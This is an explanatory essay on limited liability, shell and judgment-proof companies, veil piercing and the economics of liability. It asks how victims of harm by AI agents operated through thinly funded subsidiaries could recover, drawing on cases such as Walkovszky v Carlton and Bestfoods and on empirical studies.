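# Shell companies, judgment-proof entities and liability for what AI agents do

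## Limited liability and defendants who cannot pay

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it and do not owe its debts personally. The rule makes people willing to invest in businesses they do not run. It also allows a company to injure someone, run out of money and leave most of the damages unpaid while its owners stay rich. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over whether the benefit justifies this harm, and the same question now arises for companies whose work AI systems carry out.

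Suppose a firm registers a new company, puts $1,000 in its bank account and has an AI system do a risky job in the company's name. The job goes wrong, and a stranger suffers $1 million of harm. She sues the company and wins $1 million, but it has only $1,000, so she collects at most 0.1 percent of her award. In an American bankruptcy, injury claims rank behind secured lenders, meaning lenders with a claim on particular property. If the firm supplied the $1,000 as a secured loan, she could get nothing unless a court ranked that loan below her claim.

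To collect the rest, she has to reach the firm or an insurer. She might show that the firm itself was careless, for instance in trusting that system with that job. She might argue that the company was acting as the firm's agent, which would make the firm liable for what the company did. She might ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the company's separate legal status and making its owner pay. Or a statute may have required the company to carry insurance. Each route has its own conditions, and she may not qualify for any of the routes.

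The new company is a subsidiary, which means that another company, its parent, owns its shares. It is also a shell company, one with little or no business or property of its own. It is judgment-proof because it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could award. People can be judgment-proof simply because they are poor, but company law also lets a rich firm create a judgment-proof defendant on purpose.

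### The two directions of asset partitioning

Asset partitioning means dividing property among legal entities so that each entity's creditors can reach only that entity's assets. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) distinguished two kinds. "Defensive" partitioning, or limited liability, stops the company's creditors from taking the owners' personal property. "Affirmative" partitioning stops an owner's personal creditors from taking the company's assets ahead of the company's own creditors. In a corporation, an owner's personal creditors also cannot force a sale of the company's assets and can at most take over the owner's shares.

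In the example, defensive partitioning prevents the stranger from collecting from the firm's money. Affirmative partitioning helps her slightly, because her claim to the $1,000 comes before those of the firm's own creditors if the firm goes bankrupt.

A business can have honest reasons to divide its assets among subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a business that runs both hotels and oil fields. If one corporation holds everything, a supplier of hotel linen has to worry about oil prices, because a disaster in the oil fields could leave the linen bill unpaid. If the hotels and the oil fields sit in separate subsidiaries, the supplier has to assess only the hotels, which it understands, and it will give credit on better terms. Nobody in this example has been injured or is trying to avoid liability, so the law cannot treat every subsidiary as a trick. But companies with fewer assets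 go bankrupt more often, and a parent that sees trouble coming may take money out of the hotel company before the linen supplier gets paid.

Hansmann and Kraakman think the affirmative direction is the indispensable one, because owners could never create it by private agreement, which would require the consent of every owner's personal creditors. A company can, however, write limited liability into its contracts. English companies did so before 1855, when the law first made incorporation with limited liability generally available. They put "Limited" after their names and added contract clauses saying that creditors could collect only from the company's funds, and the courts enforced such clauses.

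A stranger injured by such a company has signed no contract with it, so no clause can bind her. Only the law can shield the owners from her claim, and Hansmann and Kraakman judge limited liability in such cases to be "of very dubious efficiency".

### Why investors get the protection

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard defense of limited liability. Someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. Without this limit, an investor with small stakes in fifty companies would risk her whole fortune on each one, so she would sensibly own shares in very few companies and watch them closely. With the limit, she can diversify, spreading her money so that no single failure hurts much, and leave the watching to others.

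Limited liability also means that a shareholder need not check how rich her fellow shareholders are, as she would if creditors could pursue all of them and the poor ones could not pay. A share is worth the same to a rich owner as to a poor one, so shares trade at one price on an open market, and a buyer can assemble a controlling block and replace bad managers. Managers can attempt ventures that will probably fail but are worth trying, such as new products, without ruining the investors. Together, these effects make capital cheaper for business.

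Limited liability moves risk from shareholders to lenders, who charge for it, so the company might gain nothing overall. Easterbrook and Fischel answer that the company still gains, because limited liability saves monitoring costs that no lender has to take on. They also point out that lenders to small companies often demand personal guarantees from the owners, while lenders to large public companies could do the same and generally do not. This suggests that the shareholders' full backing is worth less than it would cost. The argument is persuasive for loans, but it hardly applies to injured strangers, who never had a chance to ask for a guarantee.

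### Creditors who choose and creditors who do not

A bank can put a price on limited liability. Say it considers lending a company $1,000 for a year, could earn 5% on safe government bonds instead, and sees a 10% chance that the company will fail and repay nothing. To do as well on average as it would with the bonds, the bank needs an interest rate *r* such that

0.9 × (1 + *r*) = 1.05,

which gives a rate of about 16.7%. The extra 11.7 percentage points are what the owners pay for the freedom to walk away. If the bank dislikes the bargain it can ask for collateral or a guarantee, or refuse to lend. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that voluntary creditors get their compensation in advance.

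An involuntary creditor is someone who is owed money for harm they suffered and who never chose to deal with the debtor. A lender can study a company's accounts and charge more interest if the loan looks risky, but a pedestrian hit by the company's vehicle had no chance to do either. Hansmann and Kraakman based their case for unlimited shareholder liability on this difference in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can award damages.) When victims cannot bargain, the owners alone decide how much of their property to expose to the victims' claims, and they have an incentive to expose little.

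Easterbrook and Fischel count employees and consumers as voluntary creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman draw the line differently, by asking whether the victim could have judged the danger beforehand and refused the deal. By that test, a customer hurt by a hidden defect is an involuntary creditor, even though she bought the product. This test is better because the justification for limited liability is that the creditor could have priced the risk. The choice of test matters for AI because many of the people an AI system might harm will be customers who clicked through terms they did not read.

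Hansmann and Kraakman expect owners who can leave strangers unpaid to spend too little on safety and put too much money into dangerous lines of business. In the opening example, if the job earns $20,000 and carries a 5% chance of the $1 million harm, the expected harm is $50,000, and the world is better off without the job. But if the company has paid the $20,000 up to its parent before any claim arrives, the firm faces only a 5% chance of losing $1,000, an expected cost of $50. The section on oil wells and polluting plants covers the economic model behind this.

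Borrowing further reduces what claimants can recover, because lenders share the company's assets with them or take them first. Owners can also close a company and distribute its assets. State law typically lets claimants pursue those distributions for only three to five years, so a person whose disease appears after twenty years may have no one left to sue.

There was some evidence that firms behaved this way. Hansmann and Kraakman cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew faster between 1967 and 1980 than the general trend would predict. The finding fits the theory but does not quite prove it, because the data do not separate subsidiaries of large firms from independent newcomers. The tobacco company Philip Morris said it had created a holding company partly to insulate each of its businesses from the others' liabilities.

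Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability leaves some victims unpaid, but they think insurance reduces the problem. Managers can't spread their risks as investors can, because each has only one career. They therefore want the company insured for well more than its own capital, and a company without insurance has to pay them more to stay. Insurers charge dangerous companies higher premiums, so a company pays for the danger it creates even when its own capital wouldn't cover the harm.

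This reasoning fails for subsidiaries, as Easterbrook and Fischel observe. When a subsidiary fails, its managers often keep their jobs at the parent. Without some check, a parent could put a risky activity in a thinly funded subsidiary, keep the gains if it went well, let the subsidiary fail if it did not, and start another with the same people. They add that making a parent pay costs no human investor more than her stake, so it doesn't disrupt diversification or the stock market. Even the rule's best-known defenders therefore give little support for applying it to the company with $1,000. But they warn against making parents liable in every case, because small independent operators, with no parent to sue, would then undercut larger firms, which are more likely to carry insurance.

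Hansmann and Kraakman went much further, proposing to keep limited liability for contracts but abolish it for torts, even in public companies. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. California applied a rule of this kind to all corporate debts from 1849 to 1931 without crippling its economy. Such a rule can therefore work, though large tort claims were rare in those years and nobody has measured how the rule changed behavior.

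They also recognized that companies might evade liability by selling their dangerous assets to individuals with little wealth, or by incorporating in countries that refuse to enforce judgments against shareholders. For such cases they supported compulsory insurance as a fallback, though they thought it too blunt for general use. Legislatures have not followed them, and limited liability for torts remains the ordinary rule.

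### Principals, agents and AI agents

The law of agency gives the stranger a way to hold the firm liable, whoever owns the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is a statement of American common law on which courts often rely. Under it, agency arises when a person or firm, called the principal, agrees that an agent will act on its behalf and subject to its control, and the agent agrees to do so.

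Some of these relationships bring vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong even though it was not itself at fault. Employment is the usual example. If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian on his round, his employer is liable, however well it chose and trained him. The employer is not liable if he had taken the van on purely personal business. A worker is an employee for this purpose when the principal has the right to direct how the work is done, so a firm that hires an independent contractor and leaves the method to him usually avoids this liability. Hansmann and Kraakman report that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

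An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or contracts, with little supervision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent has to choose how, and it may delegate parts of the work to subagents, which are other AI agents that it starts or hires. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, insist that AI agents are still "fundamentally software". Software has no legal personality, so it cannot own property or owe damages.

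An AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. The Restatement says that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent and is an instrumentality of whoever uses it, though it adds "at present". Kolt lists scholars who would bring capable programs under agency law and many who would not. An AI subagent is not a legal subagent either, because the American Law Institute defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, also concludes that AI agents are not legal agents. It argues that the business providing the system should count as the agent and bear full responsibility for what the system does.

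If the program is treated as a tool, an injured stranger can sue its user, but the user generally pays only if she was careless herself or some stricter rule applies. An employer, by contrast, pays for an employee's carelessness even without having done anything wrong. When software does what would have been negligent in a driver or a clerk, there may be no human wrongdoer for whom the firm could answer, and the stranger then has to prove that the firm itself was at fault.

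Unlike a program, a company is a legal person, so it can hold the $1,000, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. Placing an AI agent inside a company therefore gives plaintiffs a defendant to sue, but one with little money to pay a judgment. AI agents have already begun to form companies. The insurance argument is even weaker here, because software has no career to protect and will not press anyone to buy a policy.

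A victim can go unpaid because nobody with money is legally responsible, or because whoever is responsible has no money. A firm that delegates to an AI through a shell company may cause both problems at once. When does delegating to an AI leave nobody able to pay for the harm, and which rules prevent this?

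## The taxi fleet split into ten companies

In about 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and injured him severely. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs and little else. Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton, a Seon stockholder, held stock in ten such corporations, each with two cabs. Each cab apparently carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten corporations, the company that owned the garage, and Carlton. The case reached the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, before trial, so the judges had only his allegations to consider. Judge Fuld (1966), writing for a five-to-two majority in *Walkovszky v Carlton*, remarked that splitting a fleet this way seemed to be common in the trade.

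The ten corporations shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garage. Their twenty cabs carried a total of $200,000 of insurance, but each policy covered only its own cab. Someone hit by one of Seon's cabs could therefore count on $10,000 plus whatever Seon's two cabs would sell for, and the cabs were apparently mortgaged. The medallions, the city's licenses to run a cab, were worth much more, but a city rule seems to have kept creditors from taking them.

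### Carlton's money or the fleet's

Besides suing Seon, Walkovszky could try to hold Carlton liable by piercing the corporate veil, or to hold the sister corporations liable by showing that all ten were really one business. Lawyers call the second claim enterprise liability.

Fuld did not object to the claim of enterprise liability. If a larger business was really running Seon's cabs, each corporation in it would be liable for the others' debts. In an earlier New York case, a company called Terminal had its name on the sides of the taxis and serviced, repaired and dispatched them, while four affiliated corporations held the cabs. Although Terminal owned no stock in the four, the court held it liable for an accident. But enterprise liability would have brought Walkovszky nothing from Carlton, only the garage and eighteen more cabs, which were probably mortgaged too.

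Carlton was personally liable only if he was doing business on his own account behind the corporations, for instance by moving his own money in and out of them as it suited him. Walkovszky had alleged that Carlton organized and controlled the fleet, that the corporations had too little capital and that they had mixed their assets. But he had alleged nothing specific about Carlton's own funds, so the majority dismissed the claim against Carlton.

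Fuld reasoned that if one corporation had owned all twenty cabs, its stockholders would have had limited liability, and that dividing the fleet did not make Carlton's position worse. Thousands of New York drivers had also put their own single cabs into corporations with the minimum insurance. If few assets and minimum insurance were enough to pierce the veil, every one of those drivers would be personally liable. Since a driver could lawfully set up one such corporation, setting up ten could not be fraud. Fuld concluded that if the $10,000 insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

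The comparison with a single corporation is sound for Carlton's own money, but it leaves out the harm to Walkovszky. If one corporation had owned all twenty cabs, he could have gone after all of them. Enterprise liability restores that option without letting him reach Carlton's own money.

Judge Keating, who dissented with one colleague, thought that Carlton had deliberately given the corporations too little capital and had continually drained their income since. Keating would have held shareholders personally liable if they took part in running a company that served the public and gave it too little capital for the accidents certain to happen in its business. He made an exception for companies that could not afford more insurance and for those that started out financially sound but later ran into trouble. This exception would protect many of Fuld's owner-drivers. Keating relied partly on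 a California case, *Minton v. Cavaney*, in which a girl drowned in a public swimming pool. The corporation running the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court held one of its organizers personally liable.

The two judges disagreed most sharply about the $10,000 insurance minimum. Fuld treated it as the legislature's decision about how much a cab company must have available for victims. Keating thought it was meant to provide a small fund for victims of people who could afford no more insurance, and doubted that the legislature had meant it to protect owners who could use their profits to buy more. Keating's reading fits the statute's declared purpose of ensuring that motorists can pay for the harm they do, but it would leave judges to decide after each accident how much insurance a business should have bought.

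The court allowed Walkovszky to rewrite his complaint. The new version alleged that Carlton and his associates were doing business in their individual capacities, and the Court of Appeals let it stand in 1968.

### The usual test for piercing the veil

State courts word the test for holding an owner liable for a company's debts in many ways, but most versions have two steps. The plaintiff must show that the owner and the company were not really separate, usually because the owner controlled the company completely and treated its affairs as his own. The plaintiff must also show that treating them as separate would produce a fraud or an injustice. Neither control nor an unpaid debt is enough by itself, since every sole owner controls his company and limited liability often leaves debts unpaid when a company fails.

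At both steps, judges work from lists of factors, such as whether the company had enough capital, whether the owner drained its funds or mixed them with his own, whether it kept records and held meetings, and whether anyone misled the creditor. The lists are not always consistent. Macey and Mitts, in *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), point out that some courts treat a failure to pay dividends as a reason to pierce the veil, while others treat paying them as a reason.

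In *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Thompson (1991) collected 1,583 American cases up to 1985 and recorded which factors the judges mentioned and how they ruled.

| What the court found | Cases | Share in which it pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 169 | 94% |
| Intertwined affairs | 63 | 86% |
| Too little capital | 120 | 73% |
| Neglected formalities | 151 | 67% |
| Domination and control | 551 | 57% |
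| Shared directors | 152 | 43% |

A judge who has decided to pierce the corporate veil will naturally cite whatever supports the decision, so these percentages don't measure how much each factor influenced the judges. For example, courts that called a company its owner's "alter ego" pierced in 96% of cases, but using that phrase is little more than another way of saying that the court will pierce.

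Judges seldom rely on thin capital, though it looks fairly powerful in the table. Thompson found 70 tort cases in which a court pierced, and thin capital came up in only nine of them. Macey and Mitts found no case in which a court pierced for thin capital alone. They connect this with company statutes, which generally let people start a company with very little money. A judge who made an owner pay for that alone would be penalizing him for something the legislature allows.

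Nobody has settled how much capital is enough, either, or when to measure it. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) describes how courts used to look at the money a company started with. As states dropped their minimum capital requirements, courts also began to look at what the company had when the harm occurred and whether the owner had siphoned money out. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom* (1992), a federal appeals court also counted a company's liability insurance as part of its financial responsibility. An owner who buys a reasonable policy therefore has a good defense against a claim that the company had too little capital, even if its bank account is nearly empty.

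Delaware, the leading state for American corporate law, makes piercing harder than most states do. A federal court there wrote in 1989 that piercing requires "fraud or something like it", so an owner's control of a poorly funded company is unlikely to be enough. Thompson found eleven cases under Delaware law, and the courts refused to pierce in all of them. In Oh's larger collection, published in the Texas Law Review (2010), piercing succeeded in 34% of 35 Delaware cases, and in only 21% of those against corporate parents. Both samples are small. Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies has a separate capital test, which a later section covers. The owner chooses the state of incorporation, but courts elsewhere do not always apply that state's law to an injured outsider.

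### When the parent runs the plant itself

If an owner does wrong directly, the victim can also sue the owner without piercing the corporate veil. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in its unanimous decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, had badly polluted the soil and groundwater. A subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. The cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the federal government wanted CPC to pay part of it under CERCLA, a 1980 statute that charges such costs to anyone who owns or operates a polluting facility.

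The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator, mainly because it owned all of the subsidiary's stock, chose its board and put its own officials in senior posts there. The Supreme Court held that whether CPC was itself an operator depended on what it had done at the plant, rather than on its control of the subsidiary. That control matters for piercing the veil, which the appeals court had already refused to do because the two companies kept separate identities and CPC had not used the subsidiary to commit fraud or subvert justice.

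The Court held that a parent may monitor results, oversee budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. Courts also presume that someone who is an officer of both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's work. But G.R.D. Williams, a CPC employee with no post at the subsidiary, had given directions on how it should answer environmental regulators. He could only have been acting for CPC, so the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to determine the extent of his role. It also cited a scholar's example of a parent that observes every formality and funds its subsidiary properly, but supervises its hazardous waste day by day. That parent would be liable even though nobody could pierce the subsidiary's veil.

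For AI, the decision suggests asking who actually directs the agent. A firm whose own engineers write an agent's instructions, watch its work and step in when it goes wrong is doing much more than overseeing an investment, even if a subsidiary holds the account through which the agent works. The parallel is incomplete, because CERCLA makes operators pay by statute. Without a similar statute for AI, an agent's victim would usually still have to prove that the firm had been careless.

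### How often courts pierce

Courts pierced the veil in 40% of the cases Thompson studied. When Oh extended the count to 2006, the rate was 49% across 2,908 cases. Neither found a case in which a court pierced the veil to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

These figures measure how often plaintiffs win the cases that reach judgment, which can differ from the chance that the owner of an empty company will have to pay. Suppose a hundred companies fail and leave victims unpaid. In sixty cases the owner clearly respected the company's separateness, and no lawyer thinks a suit is worth bringing. In twenty the owner clearly looted the company, and he settles. The other twenty are doubtful and go to judgment, and plaintiffs win half of them. The success rate among the judgments is 50%, although only thirty of the hundred owners paid anything. The legal scholars George Priest and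 Benjamin Klein described this selection effect in 1984, and their model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial. Oh's 49% is close to that, so it may reflect which disputes reach judgment more than how willing judges are to pierce.

Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, tried to look beyond published opinions by following suits through federal trial court dockets. About two-thirds of the suits with a piercing claim settled. They concluded that defendants can do very little to protect themselves from piercing, apart from being very big.

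The results also depend on which cases researchers include. Oh left out cases that ended on a motion to dismiss or on summary judgment, a rule that would exclude the 1966 decision in *Walkovszky*. He also left out cases brought only against limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities, although most courts will pierce an LLC's veil too and many small businesses now use that form. Matheson (2009), in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*, studied only parents and subsidiaries and found a success rate of 21% in cases from 1990 to early 2008. Oh found a rate of 39% against corporate parents over nearly the same years, 1990 to 2006, and attributed the gap to differences in how the two studies selected cases. With rates this far apart, no single figure for parents is very reliable.

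The studies agree that courts pierce the corporate veil more readily to reach a person than to reach a parent company. Thompson found rates of 43% for individuals and 37% for parent companies, and Texas Law Review gives Oh's as 52% and 41%. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, found the same tendency in 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014. Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning about subsidiaries implies the opposite. Courts may reach parent companies less often because companies with accountants and lawyers keep better records than individuals do, or because they settle their weak cases, but the counts cannot show which.

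The evidence conflicts on whether courts pierce more often for strangers or for contract partners. Thompson found that piercing succeeded in 31% of tort cases and 42% of contract cases, although most scholars had expected courts to pierce more often for involuntary creditors such as tort victims. Misrepresentation explained part of the difference, because it arises mostly between parties who know each other and courts nearly always pierce when they find it. But contract claims still succeeded more often after he removed those cases. Thompson also suggested that tort plaintiffs may have been bringing more speculative suits. A later study by Oh, which counted fraud as a separate category, found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, as did the British study. Oh's American sample is newer and larger than Thompson's and gives injured strangers some encouragement, though selection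 affects it too.

Macey and Mitts classified 1,000 court opinions by hand, then trained a simple statistical model on their wording to predict the outcomes of 8,380 more. They argued that courts pierce the corporate veil for only three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to remedy misrepresentation by shareholders seeking credit, and to stop owners from favoring themselves or particular creditors as a company fails. They found that thin capital predicted outcomes poorly.

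Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh have since repeated the exercise with a language model, and summarize their work in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, April 2026). They classified 1,000 opinions by hand, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the same opinions without seeing their answers, and combined its output with two statistical methods to predict outcomes in 16,202 others. In this larger set, both capital and corporate formalities mattered. Combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any traditional factor, which suggests that judges weigh thin capital together with other facts rather than simply adding up a list. This is consistent with Macey and Mitts, who found no case that rested on thin capital alone.

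Barnard and Oh estimate that their combined model is right about 83% of the time when it uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that accuracy holds for the opinions they did not read, the model misclassified about 2,750 of them. The estimate relies on a later Claude model's assessment of the hand classifications, so it is not a wholly independent check.

In *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz studied more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. An injured stranger has rarely been deceived, so of these two grounds she will usually have to rely on the owner having improperly taken money out.

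### A hundred companies with one agent each

Suppose one person registers a hundred companies. Each runs a single AI agent, holds $1,000 and carries $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum in this example. One of the agents causes a stranger $1 million of harm. The stranger collects $11,000 from that company and its insurer, or about 1% of her loss.

The owners in *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), a New York trial court decision, had gone further and spread their cabs over 150 corporations. The judge thought they had clearly done so to limit their losses from any accident to a small bond and two cabs. Keating cited the case in support of making shareholders pay.

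To pierce the veil, the stranger can easily show that the owner controls all hundred companies and that none of them could pay for a serious accident. Under Fuld's reasoning she needs more, such as mixed funds or missing records. Human owners often create that evidence by accident, when they pay a personal bill from a company account or forget to hold an annual meeting. Software can keep accounts and minutes for a hundred companies in order at little cost, so the evidence may not exist. She has a better chance if the owner withdraws each company's income as it arrives, because the bank records will show it. Under Keating's rule she could win without any of this if the owner was active in the business, the agents served the public and they earned enough to pay for more insurance. A later section describes AI bills that would write grounds for piercing into statute.

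Enterprise liability looks easier to establish. If the hundred agents use the same model and instructions, and the owner assigns their work from one place, the arrangement is a lot like Terminal's taxis. But the other ninety-nine companies have only $99,000 between them, and their insurance covers only their own agents. She would collect $110,000 in all, or 11% of her loss. The claim becomes valuable only if a company in the group owns something worth taking, such as customer contracts.

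Suing the owner for his own conduct looks more promising, because the number of companies then makes no difference. He chose the agents and decided what they could do without supervision, and if he did so carelessly, he owes the full $1 million. But she has to prove he was careless, which will be harder if he left the setup to another agent and knows little about what the hundred are doing. A court might well find that careless in itself, though.

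If she fails, Fuld would tell her, as he told Walkovszky, that the legislature can require more insurance. Walkovszky could at least collect the minimum, because New York already required car insurance. Where no statute requires insurance for AI agents, each of the hundred companies can lawfully operate without it, and the stranger collects $1,000.

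## Oil wells and polluting plants

Hansmann and Kraakman expected owners who can avoid compensating the strangers they harm to neglect safety and take on too much dangerous work. Shavell had already modeled this behavior mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and economists have since looked for it in factories and oil fields.

### Shavell's model

An injurer in the model is any person or firm whose activity might cause an accident. It has assets *y* and chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. An accident does harm *h*. Its probability, *p*(*x*), falls as the injurer takes more care, but each further dollar of care lowers it by less than the dollar before. The cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

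*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The efficient level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. Now suppose the injurer has to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability. Since the injurer cannot pay more than it owns, its own cost is

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where min(*y*, *h*) means the smaller of its assets and the harm. This simple version comes from a later paper, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and fits injurers who care only about average outcomes. The 1986 version also allows for injurers who dislike risk.

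If the injurer's assets (*y*) are at least as large as the harm (*h*), the two sums are identical, and the injurer chooses the efficient level of care. If its assets are smaller, it takes too little care. Suppose one more dollar of care would lower the probability of an accident by a small amount *d*. That dollar saves society *d* × *h* but saves the injurer only *d* × *y*. The injurer stops spending when *d* × *y* has fallen to one dollar, even though another dollar of care would still save society more than a dollar. The fewer assets it has, the sooner it stops, and in the 1986 model an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all.

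The injurer also takes up too many risky activities. It goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds its own cost, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, although society gains only if the benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

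### A $200,000 precaution

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $200,000 precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000, so society would gain $200,000 after paying for it.

A firm with $1 million skips the precaution, because taking it would cut the firm's expected payment from $50,000 to $10,000, a saving of only $40,000. A firm with $1,000 would save $40.

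Under strict liability, the precaution cuts a firm's risk of losing everything it has by four percentage points. It is worth its $200,000 cost once the firm's assets reach $5 million, since 4% of $5 million is $200,000. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes damages only if it failed to take due care. If courts treat this precaution as due care, a firm that takes it owes nothing even if an accident happens. The precaution then removes all five percentage points of risk, so it is worth buying once the firm's assets reach $4 million, 5% of which is $200,000.

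| The firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| $4 million | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| $5 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| $10 million | $400,000 | $500,000 |

A firm with $4.5 million would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage of negligence depends on courts being able to tell who took due care. Negligence also leaves victims to bear the $100,000 of expected harm that remains when a firm is careful, so a careful firm will accept a job worth $250,000 even though the job costs society $300,000. Strict liability would deter a rich firm from that job. Neither rule does much to deter the firm with $1 million, which can skip the precaution and profit from any job worth more than $50,000.

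Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If the firm pays for the precaution out of its assets, it has less left to lose in an accident, and in this example the threshold under strict liability drops slightly, to $4.95 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence. The threshold under negligence stays at $4 million here, so the ranking of the two rules does not reverse, but the paper's finding means that it can in other cases.

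Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance unless they are required to. If a firm with $30,000 could owe $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage pays for the $70,000 it could not have paid itself. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer buys no insurance, and under strict liability a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level.

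### Small firms in hazardous industries

If the model is right, dangerous work should move toward firms with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in work that exposes people to substances that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a firm time to close or move its assets before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that large firms therefore have an incentive to hand the dangerous steps of production to separate companies. They examined a wide range of industries and found the faster growth in small firms between 1967 and 1980 that Hansmann and Kraakman cited. In a book chapter on the same subject, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the entry of small corporations into risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

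A companion study by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing claims over workers' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to leave stages of production to other companies. That finding is closer to what the theory predicts than a rise in the number of small firms alone would be.

Neither study had data on why anyone set up a small firm or stopped doing a dangerous job in-house. Small specialists may simply have been cheaper. Federal workplace-safety regulation also began in the early 1970s, and it could have favored small firms if inspectors seldom visited them.

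### Polluting plants after *Bestfoods*

*Bestfoods* provided a better test because it changed the law in only some parts of the country. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay, as an operator, to clean up its subsidiary's site. In some regions, the parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while in others the government had to pierce the veil. The Supreme Court limited operator liability to parents that ran the plant themselves, which gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed much less in the second.

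Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared how pollution changed in the two groups. They used reports that plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003, which listed the pounds of each toxic chemical released. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and about half of the observations came from regions where parents gained protection. They compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so a company-wide cutback or a general move away from one chemical should not distort the result.

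In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. The cleanup statute mainly concerns this kind of pollution. Akey and Appel also found that these plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. Their output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were polluting more because they took less care, as Shavell's model predicts.

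The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries. That also fits the model, since a solvent subsidiary pays for its own cleanup whether or not its parent is protected. But the increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress, already had environmental liabilities, or paid its executives in ways that rewarded risk.

In a 2018 draft, Akey and Appel wrote that such comparisons suggested a "harm-shifting" motive. The published abstract drops that phrase, and the more cautious wording is better. A parent that is short of cash may put off buying new equipment without any plan to leave victims unpaid. The EPA may also have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries once it could no longer reach their parents. The study gives good evidence that parents respond to liability, but it does not show that they created subsidiaries to avoid it, because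 the plants were already in subsidiaries when the law changed.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger number, with an extra layer of subsidiaries associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But this is only a correlation, and companies in polluting industries may have more layers for other reasons, so the 5% to 9% is the more reliable estimate of liability's own effect.

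### Texas oil wells

An oil well that has stopped producing can pollute the land and water around it unless someone plugs it. Plugging costs money and earns no revenue, so an operator with old wells may do better by going bankrupt than by plugging them. A well whose operator has gone is called an orphan well, and the state usually has to plug it.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond, which is money that the state can take if an operator fails to plug its wells. The operator can put up the money itself or pay another company, called a surety, to guarantee it. The requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose their deadlines.

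*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records on these operators to see what happened as the requirement took effect. The table draws on the paper's main estimates and on further tests in its online appendix.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of operators leaving the industry in the year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of operators | Down about 5% |
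| Orphan wells per lease, among small operators that left | Down from 0.089 to 0.029 |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active rig | Down about 69% |

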